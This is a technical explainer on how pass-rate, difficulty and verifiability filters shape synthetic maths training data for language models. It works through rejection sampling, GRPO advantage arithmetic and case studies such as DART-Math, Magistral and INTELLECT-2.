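# How pass-rate, difficulty and verifiability filters shape what synthetic datasets teach

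## What the filters do and how a selection effect differs from a correctness effect

A synthetic dataset is training data whose problems, answers or both came from a model. Language model developers rely on such data because hard, well-posed problems written by people are scarce, while a model can produce new ones in bulk. Many of the new problems are broken, trivial or impossible, so developers generate far more than they need and discard much of it. For example, Reflection AI gathered several million tasks from public collections, vendors and its own generators for the reinforcement learning of Beam, an open-weight model, and kept nearly one million (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

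Two kinds of filter account for much of what is discarded from synthetic datasets. A verifiability filter keeps only problems whose answers a verifier (a program or model that accepts or rejects answers) can check. A pass-rate filter, or difficulty filter, keeps only problems that a given model solves at a rate within a chosen range, which typically excludes problems it always or never solves. Both filters save computing time and remove errors. They also change the mix of tasks, difficulties and solution styles in the dataset, which can affect what a model learns even when every answer is correct.

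### One problem through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes a problem asking how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 6 nor 10, and gives 767 as the reference answer. The problem passes the verifiability filter because a program can compare a single number with the reference. A problem that asked for a proof would often fail. Reflection AI dropped maths questions that asked for a proof, a written explanation, or several separate answers at once.

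Next, a grading model attempts the problem eight times. Its attempts measure the problem's difficulty, and it need not be the model that developers are training. Each attempt contains a reasoning trace (the text the model writes while working toward an answer) and a final answer. Six attempts take the textbook route: subtract the 166 multiples of 6 and the 100 multiples of 10 from 1,000, then add back the 33 multiples of 30, which the subtraction removed twice. Four of these reach 767, and two omit the last step and reach 734. The other two attempts work through the numbers in blocks of thirty. Both are right, but one gives its answer as 767 and the other as "759 + 8". The verifier compares strings of characters, so it rejects the unfinished sum.

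If a verifier accepts five of eight attempts at a problem, the problem's pass rate is 0.625. A filter that keeps problems with pass rates above 0 and below 1 would keep this one. Some developers set tighter limits. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried ranges as narrow as 0.4 to 0.6, which would exclude it.

The rejected "759 + 8" is a false negative, a correct answer that the verifier rejects. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Reflection AI found both in the public maths-checking library it started from, which failed to parse some answer formats and misparsed others. A wrong reference answer produces both kinds of error at once. If the model that wrote the problem had left out the 33 and recorded 734, the verifier would have accepted the two wrong attempts and rejected the six right ones. The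 pass rate would have been 0.25, so the problem would still have passed a filter that removes only problems with pass rates of 0 or 1.

A pass rate also depends on the grading model and the limit on response length. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same procedure on about 78,000 public maths problems, with eight attempts each by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On a subset that excluded problems a smaller model always solved, changing only the grading model moved 32.3% of the problems between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. Raising the limit on response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cut the share of never-solved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, because many of them had only needed longer responses.

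### What training does with the survivors

Supervised fine-tuning means training a model to reproduce the answers in a dataset, usually with their reasoning traces. Developers often get these answers by rejection sampling, in which they sample several answers to a problem and keep those the verifier accepts. In the example, the model learns to reproduce the five accepted traces token by token and never trains on the two attempts that left out the 33.

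In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on its own attempts and a verifier's score is the reward, so the dataset needs to supply only problems and a way to check the answers. In the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model generates several candidate solutions to a question, the verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and an update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. A filter applied before training therefore selects problems, while the selection among answers is repeated throughout training as the model changes.

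GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common method for that update. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a trained reward model scored the attempts; the arithmetic is the same with a verifier. The steps are these:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem.
2. Each attempt receives a reward, here 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
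4. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

In the example, the rewards average 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each rejected attempt about −1.29. The correct attempt that ended in "759 + 8" also gets −1.29, so the update discourages its sound reasoning along with its unfinished sum. If all eight rewards had been equal, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem through GRPO. A set of attempts whose rewards differ is called a gradient-carrying group. Lu and colleagues found such groups for only 12.2% of their 78,000 problems. The model failed all eight attempts on 6.3% of the problems and solved nearly all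 the others every time.

### How survival changes the mix

A short formula covers all these filters. Suppose problems arrive with distribution d(x), meaning that d(x) is the share of problem x among everything the generator writes, and suppose x survives the filters with probability w(x). The share of x in the training set is then

d(x)w(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of d(x)w(x) over all problems, which is also the fraction of the original pool that survives. Statisticians have long used the general form. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) defines a biased distribution by exactly this kind of weighting, with the weight divided by its average. If one problem is twice as likely to survive as another, the filter doubles its share relative to the other's. The mix stays as it was only if w(x) is the same for every problem.

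For a verifiability filter, w(x) is 1 or 0 depending on the form of the answer. For a pass-rate filter, w(x) would be 1 inside the range and 0 outside it if the true pass rate were known, but eight attempts give only an estimate. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts about 43% of the time, and the filter will then discard the problem as too easy. Fewer attempts make the estimate rougher. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) screened tasks with five trials each and point out that one changed outcome moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

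Answers follow the same rule within a problem. Let m(y|x) be the probability that the model writes answer y to problem x, trace included, and let a(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The kept answers have the distribution

m(y|x)a(x,y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the true pass rate. In words, they follow the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. The filter removes rejected answers and rescales what remains. It cannot add a method the model never tries, and among accepted answers it leaves the model's habits in their old proportions. In the example, counting in blocks of thirty made up two of eight attempts but only one of five kept answers. A verifier able to add 759 and 8 would have made it two of six. One formatting failure therefore cut the method's share from a third to a fifth.

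Rejection sampling combines the two formulas. If a developer samples equally often from every problem and keeps every accepted answer, problem x contributes answers in proportion to d(x)p(x), so the pass rate becomes the survival weight. If half the pool is easy problems with a pass rate of 0.9 and half is hard problems with a pass rate of 0.1, the easy half supplies 90% of the kept answers, all of which may be correct. Inspecting the answers one at a time would not reveal this shift toward easy problems, because representativeness, unlike correctness, depends on the proportions of the whole set.

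In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift outside mathematics. They drew sets of patient-monitoring facts from a known statistical model, asked a language model to turn each set into text, and checked whether the text matched the facts. On the first try, Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded on 82% of typical cases but only 18% of atypical ones, because it tended to replace the unusual facts with the usual story. The overall success rate of 66% implies that about a quarter of the cases were atypical. By the formula, a dataset of only first-try successes would be about 7% atypical. When the language model got up to ten tries with feedback on its mistakes, its success rate on atypical cases rose to 88%, which would bring their share back to about 23%. Every accepted text passed the same check in both conditions.

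Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can leave a worse training set. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove a version of this for linear regression. A fitted model generates answers with some random noise, a verifier that knows the true values accepts those within a chosen tolerance, and the model retrains on them. When only some of the model's parameters are free to change, tightening the tolerance can lower the error at first and then raise it, partly because a stricter check leaves fewer examples. And when the original model's errors are large compared with the noise, the verifier tends to accept examples the model already fits well. Linear regression is very different from a language model, so the result shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of its size.

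The shift can be corrected if every example's probability of surviving the filter is known and none is zero. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) weights each surviving example by Z/w(x), where w(x) is its survival probability and Z is a normalizing constant, so examples that were less likely to survive count for more. If a verifiability filter drops every proof, reweighting the remaining short-answer questions cannot restore the proofs. Reflection AI's generators instead rewrite requests for a derivation as questions with a short answer. This keeps the topic in the dataset, but the model in training no longer gets credit for the derivation.

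### Two comparisons that separate the effects

A selection effect is a change in what a model learns caused by which problems or answers developers kept, whether or not they are correct. A correctness effect is a change caused by whether the kept answers and reward labels are correct. Two comparisons are enough to tell them apart. The first uses the same answer checking but varies which problems or answers are kept, so any difference between the trained models is a selection effect. The second uses the same problems and solution style but varies whether the answers or labels are correct, so any difference is a correctness effect. Both comparisons need datasets of equal size, or a further comparison to measure the effect of size alone.

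*DeepSeekMath* compares two runs that fine-tuned a small model on answers marked correct by the same rule. In one run the answers came from the model as it stood at the start, and in the other they came from the model as training changed it. The runs performed alike early on, but later the one with fresh answers performed much better. Since the rule was identical, the gain came from which correct answers the model trained on. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison with problems, training on 6,922 with the same spread of difficulty as their full collection, and separately on the 862 of these that the model solved only sometimes. The smaller set produced the better model. Some of that gain may reflect cleaner labels, since a wrong reference answer can make a problem look unsolvable, but never-solved problems were too small a part of the collection for this to explain much.

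The most direct way to vary correctness alone is to damage good data on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) does this by inserting errors into between 10% and 100% of the training examples, in the trace, the final answer or both. It uses six types of error, placed early or late in the trace, and trains 361 models, one of them on clean data. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) instead used natural errors, on balanced subsets of a public maths dataset with correctness labels. Training on correct answers only gave 32.29% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and a mixture of right and wrong answers gave 32.50%, a difference well within noise. But correct-only data was consistently better on easy problems, while the mixture was 1.66 points ahead on hard ones in one test.

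Most published comparisons don't cleanly separate selection from correctness, because the verifier's verdict is tied to difficulty, length and style. Removing wrong answers also removes many attempts at hard problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning traces with the 421 that had reached correct answers, and concluded that the quality of the process can matter more than the outcome. But the correct-only set was also less than half the size, and its traces varied far less in length, with a standard deviation of about 8,300 tokens against 36,300, because the filter had mostly removed long explorations of difficult problems. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) split its traces by verdict into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect, and found that models trained only on the incorrect ones kept most of the gain. This is strong evidence that models can learn something from incorrect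 traces, but weaker evidence that correctness hardly matters. If the incorrect traces came more often from hard problems, the benefit of that difficulty could have hidden the harm from the errors.

A pass-rate filter selects problems by difficulty, but it also removes many with wrong reference answers, since a competent model fails those every time. Reflection AI warns that tasks can look too hard or too easy "for the wrong reasons", and has a model review the question, the reference and the graded attempts together to separate bad references and ambiguous wording from real difficulty. Improving the verifier also changes which problems are selected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra tests on 257 programming problems cut the average false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but also lowered the average share of solutions labelled correct that passed from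 99.99% to 89.98%. Some of the rejected solutions had wrong labels, and faulty tests rejected others. The paper's filters then dropped any problem that had lost more than a quarter of its solutions labelled correct. Training on the stricter data would therefore change both the accuracy of the rewards and the set of problems the model practises on.

The source of an answer can be confounded with its correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers can train a model better than correct solutions written by people. The model-written traces are also closer to the way the trained model already writes, so this result alone doesn't show which difference mattered. The researchers then paraphrased the human solutions into a style closer to the model's own, and reasoning scores improved. If the paraphrases preserved the mathematics, this improvement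 is a selection effect.

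## How keeping correct answers tilted MetaMathQA toward easy problems

In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to expand existing training problems into MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset of 395,000 examples. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder collection from high school competitions. Each has about 7,500 training problems. Some of the new examples reword a problem, or supply its answer and ask for one of the original numbers. Another 155,000 pair original problems with new answers, 75,000 of them for MATH. To make these, the researchers used rejection sampling: they sampled several answers to each problem and kept those that matched the reference answer.

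A year later Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined the 75,000 MATH answers. People have graded the MATH problems from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 is the largest group in the training set. MetaMathQA had no new answer for 51.1% of the level 5 problems, and answers to the other level 5 problems made up only 10.5% of the samples. At level 1, 98.1% of the problems had at least one new answer. Tong and colleagues note that the tilt is weaker on easy collections such as GSM8K. They did not measure the tilt in the reworded problems, but Yu and colleagues filtered those by the same rule.

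These percentages describe a 2023 model that scored 34.1% on the MATH test. The tilt would be much smaller if a developer repeated the exercise on MATH with a current model, since gpt-oss-120b solved most of the public maths problems in Lu and colleagues' collection on every attempt. The tilt should return on any problems that are hard for the model writing the answers.

### Equal attempts leave unequal answers

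If every problem gets the same number of attempts and only correct answers are kept, the expected number of answers kept for each problem is proportional to its pass rate. Ten attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 yield nine correct answers on average, while ten attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 yield one. The harder problem also has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of yielding no correct answers and dropping out of the dataset.

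With a hundred attempts at each problem, the harder one would be very unlikely to drop out of the dataset. But the expected numbers of correct answers would be 90 and 10, so more sampling would leave the ratio at nine to one.

A model could probably have solved most of the missing MATH problems given enough attempts. Tong and colleagues gave DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open-weight maths model with seven billion parameters, more than 100 attempts at each of 500 MATH test problems, and it solved over 90% of the problems at least once.

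### Uniform and Prop2Diff

The two remedies in *DART-Math* fix the number of correct answers to collect, and let the number of attempts vary. They work as follows:

1. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL attempts each problem repeatedly. The share of wrong answers is the problem's fail rate, which is one minus its pass rate.
2. Each problem gets a target. Under Uniform the target is 40 correct answers for every problem. Under Prop2Diff it is proportional to the fail rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.
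3. The model keeps attempting the problem until it reaches the target, and the verifier discards the wrong answers.
4. If the attempts reach a preset cap first, sampling stops and the dataset keeps whatever correct answers there are.

For the two problems above, Uniform would collect 40 correct answers each, which would take an average of 44 attempts for the easy problem and 400 for the hard one. Prop2Diff would collect about 19 correct answers for the easy problem and 173 for the hard one, and the hard problem would take about 1,730 attempts.

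The cap matters because generating attempts takes a lot of compute. With a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem, over 90% of the problems reached their Uniform target after around 5 million attempts in total. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to reach the same share. For the final datasets, Tong and colleagues met the target for over 95% of problems with about 150 million attempts, which took roughly 160 GPU-days.

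Prop2Diff averaged 107 answers per level 5 problem and 8.5 per GSM8K problem. Under both remedies, 99.1% of level 5 problems had at least one answer, compared with 62.9% under ordinary rejection sampling with the same model.

### Results at about 590,000 examples

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on each of three datasets, built with ordinary rejection sampling, Uniform and Prop2Diff. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples. Each cell in the table gives the percentage score after ordinary rejection sampling, followed in brackets by the change in points with Uniform and then with Prop2Diff.

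| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 38.7 (+4.8, +6.8) | 39.7 (+5.6, +6.9) | 53.0 (−0.1, +0.6) | 53.1 (+1.8, +3.0) |
| GSM8K | 82.3 (+0.3, −1.2) | 81.7 (+0.8, −0.6) | 88.2 (0.0, −1.4) | 90.3 (+0.1, −0.7) |
| CollegeMath | 24.2 (+2.7, +5.2) | 23.9 (+3.2, +4.9) | 41.9 (−1.8, −1.2) | 36.8 (+1.7, +1.1) |
| DeepMind-Mathematics | 35.6 (+6.4, +9.5) | 41.7 (+6.5, +6.3) | 60.2 (0.0, +1.4) | 62.8 (+1.3, +1.3) |
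| OlympiadBench-Math | 8.7 (+4.5, +6.0) | 9.3 (+4.3, +5.2) | 19.1 (+2.2, +2.6) | 19.3 (−0.2, +0.7) |
| TheoremQA | 16.2 (+0.2, +0.8) | 14.9 (+0.5, +4.5) | 27.2 (+5.3, +5.0) | 28.6 (−1.2, −0.4) |
| Average | 34.3 (+3.1, +4.5) | 35.2 (+3.5, +4.5) | 48.3 (+0.9, +1.1) | 48.5 (+0.6, +0.8) |

The gains are large for the two weaker general models and about one point for the two stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, and would gain more from new problems than from new answers. This fits their finding that DeepSeekMath-7B passed 50% on MATH after a few thousand examples and gained only about three more points from a million. They did not test the explanation by adding problems.

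Prop2Diff lowered the GSM8K score for all four models. Each drop is small (one point is about 13 of the 1,319 test problems), and the paper gives no error bars because repeated training was too expensive. Still, the drop in all four models suggests that training on data weighted toward hard problems does hurt performance on easy ones.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the hard problems needed more answers or just needed to be present. They made sure that every problem in the ordinary rejection-sampling data had at least one correct answer. This did little to raise MATH scores, so the damage on hard problems seems to come mainly from the nine-to-one proportions, and much less from the missing problems. However, when small Prop2Diff datasets left some easy problems without an answer, adding one answer for each raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points.

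### What each weighting optimises

The choice between equal attempts and equal answers has an exact meaning when a model trains on its own accepted answers. In the earlier notation, with m(y|x) for the model's probability of writing answer y and a(x,y) for the verifier's verdict, the pass rate is

p(x) = Σ m(y|x)a(x,y), summed over all answers y.

Fine-tuning on an answer y moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇log m(y|x), the gradient that makes y more likely. Accepted answers follow the distribution m(y|x)a(x,y)/p(x), so the average direction over accepted answers is

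Σ [m(y|x)a(x,y)/p(x)] ∇log m(y|x) = ∇p(x)/p(x) = ∇log p(x).

The first equality holds because m∇log m = ∇m. What remains is to count the answers that each problem contributes:

- **Equal attempts.** N attempts leave Np(x) accepted answers on average. Their total contribution is Np(x)∇log p(x) = N∇p(x), so the whole dataset pushes the model along the gradient of the summed pass rate, Σp(x).
- **Equal accepted answers.** With k answers per problem, the contribution is k∇log p(x), and the dataset follows the gradient of Σlog p(x).
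- **Answers in proportion to the fail rate.** The contribution is proportional to (1 − p(x))∇log p(x), which is the gradient of log p(x) − p(x).

Under the summed pass rate, raising one problem's pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9. It counts about six times as much under the summed logarithm (0.69 against 0.12) and about 33 times as much under the Prop2Diff weighting. Which of a problem's correct answers to keep is a separate choice that can affect the length and style of solutions.

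In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derive the p and log p results and show that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers gives the logarithm exactly. A cap on attempts partly undoes this, because a problem that hits the cap has received a fixed number of attempts and so again contributes the gradient of p. With a target of 40 correct answers and a cap of 2,048 attempts, this happens to problems with pass rates below about 2%.

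The derivation holds exactly only for the first training step. After that, the model has changed but the dataset still contains the old model's answers, so later steps no longer follow the gradient of the current p or log p. In *DART-Math*, the derivation doesn't hold even at the first step, because DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote the answers that Mistral and Llama learned from. There the weights only set how much each problem counts while one model copies another's correct solutions. The formulas explain why the remedies favour hard problems, but they don't predict the scores in the table.

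Log p is also not obviously the better goal. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling of p to p itself, and point out that a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum, always answering correctly, under any of them. The weighting can matter only if a model lacks the capacity or training to reach that optimum.

Real models do fall short, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two goals when the model writes fresh answers for every update. Its method, MaxRL, averages the update over correct attempts only, which approximates log p more closely as the number of attempts grows. On a million computer-generated mazes, a standard method that follows p did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with four. On mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. This was a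 narrower contrast than the mazes because GRPO already favours hard problems somewhat, though less than log p does.

### A selection effect, with mixed support since

All three *DART-Math* datasets used the same generator and answer checker and were about the same size, so by the two-comparison test, the differences in the table are a selection effect.

The actual error rates may still differ a little, because the checker tests only final answers. A wrong reference answer makes a problem look very hard, so Prop2Diff would collect up to 192 answers that match the wrong one. Hard problems also get far more attempts, which gives bad reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Both errors would probably make the remedies perform worse, so they are a poor explanation for the gains. Length is a more plausible confounder, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions. Uniform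 and Prop2Diff therefore probably had more training text for the same number of examples.

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) later reproduced this tilt in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, where they trained models on the models' own accepted answers over several rounds. The answers leaned toward easy MATH problems, and the imbalance grew with each round. Supplying a reference solution wherever the model had found no correct answer improved the results, though this changed the source of the answers as well as the mix of easy and hard problems.

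Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of Uniform in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, training two vision-language models on their own answers to 7,980 visual maths problems. They repeated accepted answers until every solved problem had the same number, and this beat ordinary self-training in all four settings, by 0.9 to 2.3 points on average after five rounds. Two other remedies, limiting the answers per problem and making extra attempts where the model had failed, each helped in three settings and hurt in the fourth.

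Favouring hard problems even more did not help there. In the one setting where Guo and colleagues tried it, repeating answers to favour hard problems scored 41.7, compared with 42.3 for equal numbers and 41.4 for no rebalancing. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since a hard problem may have only one or two accepted answers to repeat. Prop2Diff avoids this by sampling new answers, which takes much more compute. Dropping the always-solved problems altogether, which is closer to the filters behind the Magistral and INTELLECT-2 models, scored 41.3.

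Two text-only projects are less encouraging. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) made up to 100 attempts at the hardest problems, but reports only marginal gains from training an already fine-tuned model on the resulting data alone. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) found that scores often fell when difficulty was measured by something other than the model being trained, and only measurements on that model helped consistently. *DART-Math* used an outside measurement and still improved scores, so the mismatch doesn't always prevent gains. But the problems that are hard for DeepSeekMath-7B-RL may not be the most useful ones for training Mistral-7B.

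Studies also disagree about how far practice on hard problems carries over to easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rank problems in six datasets by difficulty, and found that neither easy nor hard training data improved models consistently across the whole range. The small GSM8K losses under Prop2Diff agree with that finding. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), however, found that models trained with reinforcement learning on the two hardest of five levels also did well on easy problems, while models trained on easy problems did not improve on hard ones.

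The training method may explain some of this disagreement. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal. Models trained only on GSM8K and models trained only on very hard problems scored within two points of each other on average.

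## Keeping only the problems a model sometimes solves in Magistral and INTELLECT-2

Tong and colleagues kept every problem and spent extra attempts on the hard ones. Developers who train with GRPO commonly discard the easiest and hardest problems instead, because groups of attempts at them rarely produce a gradient. Mistral, a French AI company, did this for its first reasoning model, Magistral, and reduced 699,000 maths problems to 38,000.

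### Magistral's two grading passes

The filtering, as *Magistral* (2025) describes it, went as follows:

1. A format filter removed proofs, multi-part questions and other problems with answers that a program could not check reliably. This left 501,000 problems.
2. Mistral Large 2, an existing general-purpose model, attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed the problems it never solved and those it solved at a high rate.
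3. Mistral used the survivors to train a model with 24 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. This model served only as a grading model.
4. The 24B model attempted the whole original set 16 times per problem, including everything that the pass by Mistral Large 2 had rejected. Mistral again removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved.
5. Mistral removed any problem where most of the 24B model's attempts agreed on one answer and the reference answer was different.

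The final 38,000 problems are about 8% of the 501,000. Mistral doesn't report how many problems were left after the earlier pass, so the number that re-grading recovered is unknown.

Magistral grades problems twice because a weak model can fail every attempt at a hard problem, just as it would at an impossible one. Suppose Mistral Large 2 solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%, and the filter would then discard the problem as unsolvable. If the 24B model solves the same problem 30% of the time, the chance of 16 failures is 0.3%. Grading only with Mistral Large 2 would therefore have removed many of the hard problems that a stronger model could learn from.

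The consensus rule in the last step is meant to remove problems with wrong reference answers. In the earlier example about whole numbers divisible by neither 6 nor 10, five of eight attempts gave 767, so the rule would have dropped the problem if the reference had mistakenly been 734. But the rule can't distinguish a wrong reference from a mistake the model makes consistently. If the reference were right and most attempts failed to add back the 33 multiples of 30, the rule would drop a sound problem that exposes a weakness in the model. The rule therefore makes the labels more accurate but also shifts the selection away from problems with tempting wrong answers.

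Reinforcement learning raised the score of the starting model, Mistral Medium 3, from 26.8% to 73.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Mistral's ablations don't include a run on the unfiltered problems, so we can't tell from them how much the filter contributed. As the model improved, Mistral made the training data harder, partly by adding back complicated problems it had filtered out earlier.

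### INTELLECT-2's range and its reward curves

INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with computers contributed by outside participants. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe a preliminary experiment with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its rewards barely rose when they trained it on an unfiltered maths collection, but rose substantially when they kept only the problems it had solved one to four times in eight attempts, a pass rate of 12.5% to 50%.

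These curves show the model's average reward on its own training problems, so filtering the problems would change the curves even if it had no effect on learning. Suppose the model always solves half the pool, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 30% at an average rate of 0.3. If training raises that last rate to 0.5, the average reward over the whole pool rises from 0.59 to 0.65. On a filtered set containing only that last group, the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the same improvement appears more than three times as large.

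Some of the difference was probably real, because filtered batches contain more groups that produce a gradient, so the model learns more from each step. Measuring it would require evaluating both runs on the same test set. Even then, the effect of selecting problems by difficulty would be mixed with the effect of removing incorrect data, since the never-solved problems that the filter drops include those with wrong reference answers.

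A range set from so few attempts also has imprecise cutoffs. The table shows the chance that a problem survives each of two rules. The first, which is the most generous reading of Magistral's filter, keeps a problem if 16 attempts include at least one success and one failure. The second, from INTELLECT-2, keeps a problem if one to four of eight attempts succeed.

| True pass rate | Mixed result in 16 attempts | One to four successes in 8 attempts |
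|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.5% |

By chance, INTELLECT-2's filter excludes more than a third of problems with a true pass rate of 0.5 and keeps about a fifth of those at 0.7.

Prime Intellect used the same 7B model to filter the training data for INTELLECT-2 itself, which started from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. QwQ-32B could probably solve many of the kept problems nearly every time, and some of the problems the 7B model never solved may have been the right difficulty for the larger model. During training, Prime Intellect also discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward, and kept sampling until each batch was full. This keeps problems that are too easy out of the batches, but it can't restore hard problems that the 7B filter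 already removed.

### OpenDataArena's range between two models

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, used different models to set the lower and upper limits on difficulty. They built a maths dataset for supervised fine-tuning with OpenDataArena, their platform for comparing training datasets. They first removed duplicates, test questions and problems in unsuitable formats, which reduced the pool from 11.4 million problems to 3.3 million. Qwen3-8B then attempted each problem four times without writing a reasoning trace, and they kept only the 815,300 problems that it failed every time. Next, Qwen3-30B-A3B attempted each of these five times with reasoning traces, and they kept the 459,600 that it solved at least once.

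Both cuts are rough because they use so few attempts. The second, for example, drops about 59% of the problems that the larger model solves 10% of the time. Problems that the larger model always solves can stay, which makes sense for supervised fine-tuning because a model can learn from a correct answer without needing a mix of successes and failures.

After fine-tuning on the dataset, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.1% on nine maths benchmarks, compared with 26.8% after training on OpenMathInstruct-2, which has a million examples. The two datasets differ in their problems and in the model that wrote the solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Difficulty filtering doesn't always help fine-tuning, and it lowered scores in OpenMMReasoner, a multimodal reasoning project.

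### Why mixed results carry the most signal

Let R be the reward for one attempt, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since R² = R, the average of R² is also p, and the variance of the reward is

p − p² = p(1 − p).

This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show exactly how the variance enters a GRPO update. If k of G attempts succeed, the update from that problem is

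[√(k(G − k)) / G] × (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ is the average gradient that makes the correct attempts more likely and s₋ is the same for the incorrect ones. The factor in square brackets is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the factor would be the variance, which falls away faster on either side of the middle. In a group of eight, the factor is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one success and zero for none. One success in eight therefore produces an update about two thirds as strong as an even split, if s₊ and s₋ differ by the same amount.

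Davis and Recht work out what the division makes GRPO optimise on average. With m(y|x) again for the model's probability of writing answer y, consider groups so large that their mean and standard deviation match the true values p and √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then

E[(R − p)∇log m(y|x)] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The equality holds because R∇log m averages to ∇p, as in the derivation for rejection sampling, and ∇log m averages to zero, since probabilities sum to one. The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p).

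This objective weights a small gain in pass rate by 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Problems with middling pass rates can still carry the most signal, because the weight multiplies ∇p, and a pass rate near 0 or 1 is usually hard to move. In the simplest case, where a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the whole update is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at p = 0.5. A language model shares its parameters across problems, so it won't follow this curve exactly.

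The extra weight is also smaller at realistic group sizes. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives a weight of about 1.9 at p = 0.5 and at most about 2.6 as p approaches zero. The division may matter little in practice. Mistral compared normalising within each group, normalising across a whole batch and not normalising at all, and found no significant difference in test scores or response length.

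Bae and colleagues offer another argument for the middle. They consider an ideal model that balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They claim that the distance between the two models, measured by KL divergence, is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the penalty. This can't be right in general. Their own exact expression for the distance is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β,

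which equals 0.120 at p = 0.5 and β = 1, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the exact distance peaks near p = 0.1. The claimed minimum is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. In any case, the distance to an ideal model doesn't determine how quickly training will approach it.

### Dropping a group and dropping a problem

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, includes a step called dynamic sampling. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), DAPO finishes all the attempts, drops the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and replaces them with new problems to keep the batch full. Magistral's training also dropped such groups.

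Dropping uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, changes the size of the average update but not its expected direction, as long as correctness is the only reward and no separate penalty applies. This is because a uniform group contributes an update of zero. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, based on 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each of 215,608 maths problems. Dropping that share makes the average update about 1.8 times as large, and refilling the batch makes it less noisy.

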